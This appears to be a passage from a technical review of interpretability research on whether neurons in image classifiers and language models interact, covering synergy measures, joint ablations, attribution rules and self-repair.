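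When all the neurons of a digit network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. Most of the least informative neurons were in the first hidden layer, and the second layer depended on their general features to build more specific ones. When each layer was ranked separately, the informative neurons usually mattered more, at least in ReLU networks.

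In the first hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, removing neurons in order of information had almost the same effect as removing them at random. These neurons varied a lot between pictures, but each carried little information about the label, and Amjad and colleagues believe that they are informative only jointly. In the fourth hidden layer, about 100 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but disabling the network required removing about 250, which suggests redundancy.

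They also noted that two neurons can each carry no information about the label and still determine it together, if the label is their exclusive-or. They suggested that such synergistic information may deserve more weight in shallow layers than unique information, which only one neuron carries, and that the reverse may hold in deep layers. This is a conjecture, since they measured only the information carried by single neurons and left separating unique, redundant and synergistic information to future work.

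Their ablations don't show causal interaction either, because ranking a layer's neurons will also do little better than chance if the neurons make many small, similar contributions that simply add up. The fourth hidden layer is the last one before the output, so its neurons don't interact in their effect on a label's score. They can still be redundant for accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which label scores highest.

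Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, separated the kinds of information. They asked how many neurons one has to observe at once, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. This average is 1 if single neurons reveal everything. It is 1.89 for two neurons with eight activation levels each when the label is the exclusive-or of their thresholded values.

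Their digit network had three consecutive layers of five neurons each, and across 20 training runs this number fell from each layer to the next. It was also lower in the later of two five-neuron layers in a CIFAR-10 network. This is better evidence for the conjecture than the ablations, but it comes from unusually narrow layers near the output. A full decomposition has 7,579 parts for five neurons and more than 7.8 million for six, so nobody can apply it directly to a wide early layer. The trend also depends on the measure. Ehrlich and colleagues calculated an alternative measure by Reing and colleagues for the digit network's three layers, and it did not decrease with depth.

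### The opposite pattern

In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) reported redundancy in the first layer and synergy in the last. They trained 20 networks to classify digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and all reached at least 96% accuracy.

Their measure, O-information, is positive for a set of variables if redundancy dominates and negative if synergy does. For two neurons and a label it equals

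I(neuron 1; label) + I(neuron 2; label) − I(both neurons; label),

where I stands for the information that one thing carries about another. This gives −½ for p and q above and +1 for the two copies of the label. In each layer, Clauw and colleagues looked for the group of neurons with the lowest O-information and the group with the highest, always including the label. They searched exhaustively for groups of six, and built larger groups by adding one neuron at a time. They suggest that the first layer detects edges that many digits share, and that the last layer specialises in the classification.

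To test whether the synergistic groups matter, the researchers reset the networks to their initial weights and retrained only the most synergistic group in each layer, leaving the other neurons frozen. Accuracy fell less than when they retrained random neurons or neurons chosen for their individual information about the label. This is some evidence that the groups are useful, but retraining lets neurons take on new functions. The test also used groups from every layer, so it doesn't check the difference between early and late layers.

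Clauw and colleagues say their findings seem to contradict those of Amjad and colleagues, and they attribute this to the use of measures that consider one neuron at a time. But both sets of results could be right, for several reasons.

With more than two neurons, O-information also counts dependencies that have nothing to do with the label. If three neurons are all on half the time and all off the other half, and the label is unrelated to them, their O-information is +1 even though they carry no information about the label. First-layer neurons could therefore carry redundant information about the picture even if the label can be recovered only from many of them together. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) measured the overlap between image filters, without using the label, in networks trained on CIFAR-100, which contains object photographs with 100 labels. In early layers,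 filters of the same type overlapped 1.14 to 1.25 times as much as filters of different types, and this gap shrank with depth.

Searching for the most synergistic group also finds an extreme case, which need not be typical of the layer. Ehrlich and colleagues warn that information that looks synergistic within a sample of neurons may be available from a single neuron outside the sample. The last layer could therefore contain a strongly synergistic group even if most of its neurons are individually informative.

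Clauw and colleagues transformed each variable to a normal distribution and then calculated the entropies as if all the variables were jointly normal, so their estimates reflect only correlations between pairs. An exclusive-or has no such correlations, so its estimated O-information would be 0. The method can detect synergy like that of p and q, where one neuron cancels noise in another, but this kind of synergy requires no causal interaction.

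However much synergy Clauw and colleagues find in the last hidden layer, its neurons don't interact in their effect on a label's score either.

### Interactions between inputs

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, tracked the joint effects of inputs from layer to layer. At each layer they trained a linear classifier to do the network's task from that layer's activations. They masked the inputs in every combination and recorded the classifier's log odds for the correct label. From these log odds they calculated AND and OR terms for each set of inputs, like those Zheng and colleagues used for coalitions. They ignored any term less than 5% as strong as the strongest in the layer.

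They used only a small number of patches or words per example to limit the computation. The image networks were a seven-layer fully connected network, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The language models were BERT and DistilBERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The final output contained only about 22 strong terms per MNIST image and 46 per CIFAR-10 image.

They compared each layer's terms with those of the final output.

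| Part of the network | What the linear classifiers contained |
|---|---|
| Early layers | Fewer terms with many inputs than in later layers |
| Early and middle layers | Most of the terms in the final output, plus many that later disappear |
| Later layers | Fewer surplus terms; some very large terms appear, but unstably |

In ResNet-20, the later layers mostly discarded terms with many inputs and added none. Terms with few inputs were more likely to recur in other networks trained for the same task, and they changed less when Cheng and colleagues added noise to the input. Discarding terms with many inputs may therefore help a network to generalise.

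These results show interactions between words that the layers below have computed, not interactions between a layer's neurons. The classifier's log odds for one label against another are a weighted sum of activations, so the neurons don't interact in producing them. For a two-label task such as sentiment, any joint effect of two words that the classifier picks up must already be present in the activation of at least one neuron.

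The terms that a layer still lacks are better evidence of what the layers above have to do. Most of the final terms become more complete with depth, so the later layers have less left to build. This gives some indirect support to the suspicion about early layers. But later layers can also build a joint effect of two inputs without any interaction between neurons, for instance by squaring the activation of a single neuron that adds the two inputs.

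A linear classifier can also pick up information that the network never uses. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) avoids this problem by removing the part of a language model's activation that depends jointly on particular inputs, then letting the model continue. With three input variables, removing the joint part for one pair drastically changed accuracy at layer 15, and removing the three-way part did so at layer 18. Removing the joint parts for the other two pairs made almost no difference. The model therefore uses some interactions between inputs, and which ones matter depends on the layer.

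### Word combinations in language models

The clearest evidence that early layers use groups of neurons comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To find out how many neurons it takes to detect each of more than 100 features of text, the researchers trained linear classifiers that could use only a few MLP neurons.

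One set of features consisted of 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different separately. Many neurons in early layers distinguished a compound almost perfectly from other pairs containing one of its words, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated word combinations. In one case, the summed activation of three neurons in the same layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. By combining neurons this way, a model can recognise far more word combinations than it has neurons.

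Gurnee and colleagues also showed that this kind of coding has a signature, large input weights combined with large negative biases. They found it mainly in the first quarter of the layers. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed instead to represent general properties of a text, such as being in French. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, and hardly affected other text.

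But neurons that represent a feature as a group don't necessarily interact. Later layers might average three compound-word neurons a, b and c, which involves no interaction. Or a later neuron might compute max(a + b + c − 2, 0), an AND gate, in which the three do interact. Both computations give the three neurons the same Aumann–Shapley scores. A threshold like this seems plausible, since the model has to ignore unrelated text that activates only one or two of the three. The linear classifiers can't show whether trained models use one, because that depends on the layers above.

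The negative biases are more direct evidence of thresholds. A neuron with a large negative bias stays off unless enough of its inputs are present, so those inputs interact. In a language model, the inputs include neurons in earlier layers as well as the words. This suggests that neurons interact even at the start of the network, but the weights alone don't show how strongly this interaction affects the output.

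Gurnee and colleagues caution that a feature that requires several neurons may be a combination of simpler features that each have their own neuron, such as being alive, being female and playing soccer. They also say that classifiers like theirs offer limited insight into causation.

Using an information measure, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern across depth in language models, with the most synergy in the middle layers and more redundancy in the early and late ones. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, they recorded the size of each attention head's output while a model generated 100 tokens, then calculated how much information pairs of heads jointly carry about their own next values. The pattern appeared in several model families. It emerged during training, so it isn't just a result of the architecture.

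This is neither label synergy nor causal interaction, and it doesn't cover MLP neurons, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. They found that removing the most synergistic heads changed the models' behaviour more than removing random heads. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. These tests show that the synergistic heads are important, but not that they interact.

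### Joint ablation by layer

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies considered here measures causal interaction between neurons in the same layer and then compares layers. The closest comparison is still the 2018 experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues. In that experiment, summed scores predicted the effects of group ablations less well in the first convolutional layer than in the second, but they did not adjust for how much each ablation changed the output.

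That adjustment matters because the size of an interaction depends on how far the activations move. Suppose the output is ab, where a and b are activations that both equal 1. Lowering either one by δ reduces the output by δ, but lowering both by δ reduces it by 2δ − δ². The interaction has size δ², which grows faster with δ than the separate effects do, so a layer whose activations lie further from their baselines can seem more interactive even if the later layers compute the same function.

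*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for single components of a transformer. The interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it is at most the product of the change in the component, the change in the bypass, and the greatest curvature of the output between the two states. The interaction also equals the difference between the component's noising and denoising effects, so it is easy to measure.

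In GPT-2-small, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name-completion task, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.509. In GPT-2-medium it fell to 0.15. A comparison of layers could therefore give different answers for different prompts.

Researchers have found several examples of interaction in late layers through joint ablations. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) removed pairs of important MLP neurons from two language models and found the largest interactions between late layers. But the two neurons in each pair were in different layers, and the interactions were too noisy to form a consistent pattern. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) found interactions among whole layers in seven models, including some that involve three or more layers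 and that no test of pairs can detect. Neither experiment isolates the neurons of one layer.

The late attention heads that GPT-2-small uses to copy the correct name are a clearer case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured the model's preference for the correct name as 2.57 before any heads were removed.

| Heads removed | Drop in preference |
|---|---|
| The three main heads | 0.28 |
| The main heads and their backups, eleven in all | 1.30 |
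| The same eleven heads one at a time, effects added up | 0.67 |

Because of the backups, removing all eleven did almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum. Comparing depths using random neurons could therefore miss strong interactions within small groups, while using the most important neurons could overstate how common interaction is.

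## Tests of whole neuron groups in language models

A group of twelve neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of such groups of MLP neurons in four language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz was responding to a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons changed a larger model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The demonstration showed that the group mattered, but not how many of its neurons were necessary or whether their effects were additive.

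For each question, Yavuz measured the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus that of one particular wrong answer. A subset's effect is how much the margin falls when its neurons' activations are replaced at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Yavuz chose the twelve neurons by taking the six with the largest measured individual effects and then the next six according to a gradient estimate.

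### Additive effects without relevant content

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capitals, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting the twelve neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect. The effects were almost perfectly additive. The sums of the single-neuron effects fitted the subset effects with an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 1.00, and no pair interacted noticeably. Zeroing the same neurons on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24%.

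But replacing the twelve activations with their values on other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% or less. The activations hardly vary between questions. A typical one had a size of about 2.5 and differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12. The neurons therefore supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, with no sign that they carry information about the country in the question.

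Aumann–Shapley attribution with a zero baseline would presumably give these neurons high scores that predict the effect of zero ablation well. With values from other questions as the baseline, the scores would be close to zero and would predict the result of the replacement test equally well. Additivity supports using one number per neuron, but it doesn't show which baseline makes that number meaningful.

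The effects were also small. No subset lowered the margin by half, and small changes to a smooth function are roughly additive anyway.

### Questions that combine two facts

Yavuz's other experiment produced larger effects. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba before it can identify Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the simpler question of who the main character is, and copied the activations of twelve neurons from that run into a run on the full question. This often changed the preferred answer to "Simba". Yavuz wrote twenty such questions and tested each model on the 10 or 11 that it could answer. Copying the activations of twelve random neurons never changed an answer.

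| Measurement | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the preferred answer changed | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| R² of a scaled additive fit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope of the fit | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs that interacted | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |
| Changed answers that two non-overlapping subsets could each produce | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

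Few pairs interact, which is good evidence for scoring these neurons individually. The additive fit alone would be weaker evidence. For example, if the twelve neurons formed six AND gates whose outputs add up, a scaled additive fit would have a slope of 0.73, not far from those in the table. But six of the 66 pairs, or 9%, would interact strongly, whereas Yavuz found between 0.6% and 1.7%.

The pair counts can also miss weak interactions that matter together. Yavuz counted a pair only if its interaction exceeded both 5% of the group's full effect and three times the measurement noise. If twelve equally strong neurons overlapped equally in all 66 pairs, a slope of 0.8 would require an interaction of only 0.9% of the full effect per pair. No pair would be counted, but the full group's effect would be only 63% of the sum of the single effects. A complete score would also assign any six of the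 neurons half of the full effect, although they would produce about two thirds of it.

The pair tests left the other ten neurons unchanged, so they can't detect effects that appear only when three or more neurons change. The full set of 4,096 measurements does include those effects and would be enough to calculate exact Shapley values and interaction indices for each group. Yavuz published the saved results but didn't compare attribution rules.

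A slope below one means that the replacements are partly redundant ways of producing "Simba", like inputs to an OR gate. For the original answer, the same slope can mean that the replaced parts were needed together, like inputs to an AND gate, which a single replacement is enough to disable.

Non-overlapping subsets can each change the answer without being redundant. If the neurons' effects simply added up to more than twice the margin, two halves of the group could each be enough. The median effect of the full group was 1.5 to 1.9 times the margin, so this can't explain all the cases in Llama and Gemma. But it helps to explain why such subsets were more common when the margin was small. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin, although Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results.

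Part of the effect was also unrelated to Simba. Copying activations from a different two-fact question, which disrupted the original answer without supplying the new one, lowered the margin by about half as much as copying them from the matching simpler question.

The choice of neurons limits the result most. Both of Yavuz's criteria would exclude the neurons of an OR gate, and Yavuz acknowledges that the criteria may miss neurons that matter only jointly. The finding that pairs rarely interact therefore applies to neurons that have individual effects. Yavuz also didn't compare groups from early layers with groups from late ones.

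### Groups chosen for their synergy

Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026), in *Hedonic Neurons*, took the opposite approach and built groups from pairs that seemed to interact. They fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Pythia with about 7 to 8 billion parameters for search tasks, such as scoring how relevant a passage is to a query, and examined the neurons in MLP layers 7 to 14. They ablated a neuron by resetting its weights to their values before fine-tuning. They defined the synergy of two neurons as the pairwise interaction I from the two-player game, calculated from the model's task score with all the other neurons on and averaged over inputs. They interpret a positive value as meaning that removing both neurons has a larger effect than the two separate removals added together, but the formula implies that the effect is smaller, as with an AND gate.

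Their method comes from hedonic games, in which players rate a group only by its members. It forms coalitions of neurons in four steps:

1. Draw 800,000 random groups of 2 to 10 neurons.
2. For each neuron, rate the groups that contain it by its average synergy with its three best partners there, and keep the best group.
3. Link the neuron to those three partners.
4. Find a set of neurons whose links all stay inside the set, make it a coalition, remove it and repeat the process with the remaining neurons.

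The aim is stability, which here means 90% confidence that at most one in ten groups drawn this way would have a higher rating for every member than that member's final coalition.

The table shows the relevance scoring results. The clusters contain neurons with similar average activations, and the ranges cover the three models. Ranking quality runs from 0 to 1, and the fine-tuned models scored about 0.75.

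| Groups | Average synergy of pairs | Drop in ranking quality when one group is ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.02 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Clusters | −0.19 to −0.13 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Coalitions | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The coalitions' activations also predicted relevance better, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.21 for the clusters.

The algorithm selects for high synergy, so it's unsurprising that the coalitions have it. The ablation results show that the coalitions matter, but Chowdhury and colleagues didn't compare the drop in ranking quality from ablating each coalition with the sum of the drops from ablating its neurons separately. They also didn't compare the coalitions with equally large groups of the highest-scoring single neurons. Ablating those groups might have reduced ranking quality as much.

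A more serious problem is that, by Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, every pair of neurons should have a synergy of exactly zero. They measure the task score in the middle of the network by applying the weights of the final output directly to the layer's result, before any later layer runs. This makes the task score a weighted sum of the layer's neurons, so the neurons don't interact, just as those in a classifier's last hidden layer don't. The non-zero values presumably come from a nonlinear step that the formula leaves out, such as normalising the layer's output. Even if they are real, they don't show how later layers combine the neurons, which is where interactions would make individual scores misleading.

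Chowdhury and colleagues also traced coalitions from one layer to the next, using the strength of the weights between them. Depending on the model, task and layer, 47% to 78% of coalitions had no clear successor and at most 0.5% merged with others. One might expect more merging if later features mostly combined earlier ones. But Chowdhury and colleagues describe the tracing as exploratory, and it ignores connections that skip a layer.

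### Groups that recur across prompts

Researchers can also use individual scores to find groups of neurons, as *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* does for Llama 3.1 8B. For each of ten million prompts, the researchers found the five neurons in each layer with the highest activation times gradient. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance, then used the links to divide the neurons into groups.

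They then tested the groups on new prompts, in some or all of the layers each group covered. A group passed on a prompt if it met three conditions:

- Removing the group changed the model's prediction substantially.
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers also changed it substantially.
- Keeping the group and removing the other neurons in those layers changed it little.

The last two tests spared 17 neurons that score highly on more than a fifth of prompts.

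Groups of up to 128 neurons passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, and in at least twelve layers on 3.3%. When the researchers shuffled neurons between groups, the groups passed in at least one layer on about 3% of prompts. Individual scores can therefore be used to find groups with a joint function. The search could have missed such groups on the other 90% of prompts.

One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Each neuron is in a different layer, from layer 2 to layer 14. The researchers removed almost all the other MLP neurons in those six layers and tested all 64 subsets of the group. They measured the damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the next-word probabilities are unchanged and grows as they differ more from the original ones. The table identifies each neuron by its layer.

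| Neurons kept | Measured damage | Damage if the neurons' effects on the log odds add up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.56 | 4.57 |
| 14 only | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 | 0.20 |
| All except 14 | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.07 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| All except 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| All six | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one left, but removing it or any other single neuron from the full group changes almost nothing. The researchers call this redundant voting. It resembles an OR gate, and leave-one-out effects would reflect almost none of the group's importance.

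Even so, the neurons may not interact in the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes each neuron adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a word that begins with a vowel. The log odds start at −4.5, and the neuron in layer 14 adds 4.6, the one in layer 5 adds 4.5, the one in layer 12 adds 1.9, and the other three together add 2.8. At log odds of x the damage is ln(1 + e⁻ˣ), plus 0.06 for removing the other neurons. The close fit is only weak evidence, because the calculation has six adjustable numbers and there are only eight measurements. But it shows how neurons with additive effects can look redundant, since raising the log odds further hardly changes the probabilities once a vowel is nearly certain.

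If so, an attribution of the log odds would fully describe each neuron, while an attribution of the damage would have to divide a strongly redundant effect among the neurons. Other groups have less redundancy of either kind. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the damage from 0.05 to 7.37.

### When the scale determines the gate

Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure the model's output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into parts that each detect one pattern in the incoming activations and write one pattern to the output. On a prompt with an open angle bracket, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating one part lowered this to 0.158, ablating another part alone lowered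 it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046.

| Scale | Sum of the separate drops | Joint drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.693 | 0.501 | +0.192 |
| Log odds | 3.187 | 3.221 | −0.034 |
| Log probability | 2.053 | 2.476 | −0.423 |

The same four measurements look like a partial AND gate in probabilities, a partial OR gate in log probabilities and almost no interaction in log odds. A claim that two components form an AND or OR gate is therefore incomplete without the scale. This dependence on scale also makes the studies of neuron groups harder to compare, because Yavuz measured differences between answer scores, while the researchers who found the vowel group measured changes in probabilities.

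### Self-repair

When researchers remove one component, others sometimes change their behaviour to compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2-small do. This is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues, whom Yavuz cites, found that later layers also compensate for ablated ones, and called this the Hydra effect.

In self-repair, a backup neuron may stay off until the original neuron fails, whereas in an ordinary OR gate both neurons are already on. Suppose neuron a contributes 1 to the output, and a backup b in a later layer has activation 0.7 × (1 − a). The output is a + b = 0.7 + 0.3a. In a's layer, the Aumann–Shapley score of a and its leave-one-out effect are both 0.3. These values correctly predict the effect of removing a, but they greatly understate what a does on the actual input, where it supplies the entire output.

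The backup neuron, b, is harder to detect. Its activation is 0 on the actual input, so with a baseline of 0 it doesn't change along the straight path, and its score is 0. Ablating b alone also changes nothing. Conductance gives b a score of −0.7, as if it had reduced the output, because b falls from 0.7 to 0 as a rises from 0 to 1. Only removing both neurons shows that b can supply 0.7. Measuring pairs within one layer would also miss this, since the two neurons are in different layers.

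Whole circuits can also have alternatives. Yavuz cites *All circuits lead to Rome* (2026), which found circuits with different structures for the same task. One was very small, yet no single connection in it was indispensable.

### What small groups leave out

Keeping a group and removing everything else can make the group look more complete than it is. After "The princess lost", the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They found six parts of the weights that were enough to produce this answer, and with all the other parts removed, the probability rose to 0.895. They then searched for the most damaging combination of full and partial removals of those other parts, and the one they found reduced the probability to less than 0.0005.

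If the other parts were irrelevant, no combination of them should have mattered. The six parts promote "her", but they don't suppress the parts that promote other words. Removing everything else at once removes those parts too, which hides the omission. When Bushnaq and colleagues chose a group that could withstand such searches, it contained 150 parts. This may be too many, because a worst-case search can exploit noise in parts that hardly matter, and the researchers don't know how much robustness to require. The neuron groups in Llama 3.1 8B had to pass only the easier kind of test, so some of them may also leave out a large part of the computation.

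Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients to draw attribution graphs, in which each edge shows how strongly one part influences another. They caution that such a graph isn't enough to compute the model's output, because its edges don't represent the functional relationship between the parts. As in the Local Interaction Basis, one number per edge can't show a joint effect. Gradients can also underestimate the effect of an ablation, for example when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one word.

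Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to find nonlinear interactions by measuring how often two parts strongly feed the same MLP neurons at the same time. Most pairs overlapped little, and a few parts accounted for many of the large overlaps. This gives some hope that the parts can be studied separately, but the measure doesn't show how much an interaction affects the output. The second of the four layers had especially many overlaps, which they think may mean their method divided that layer badly.
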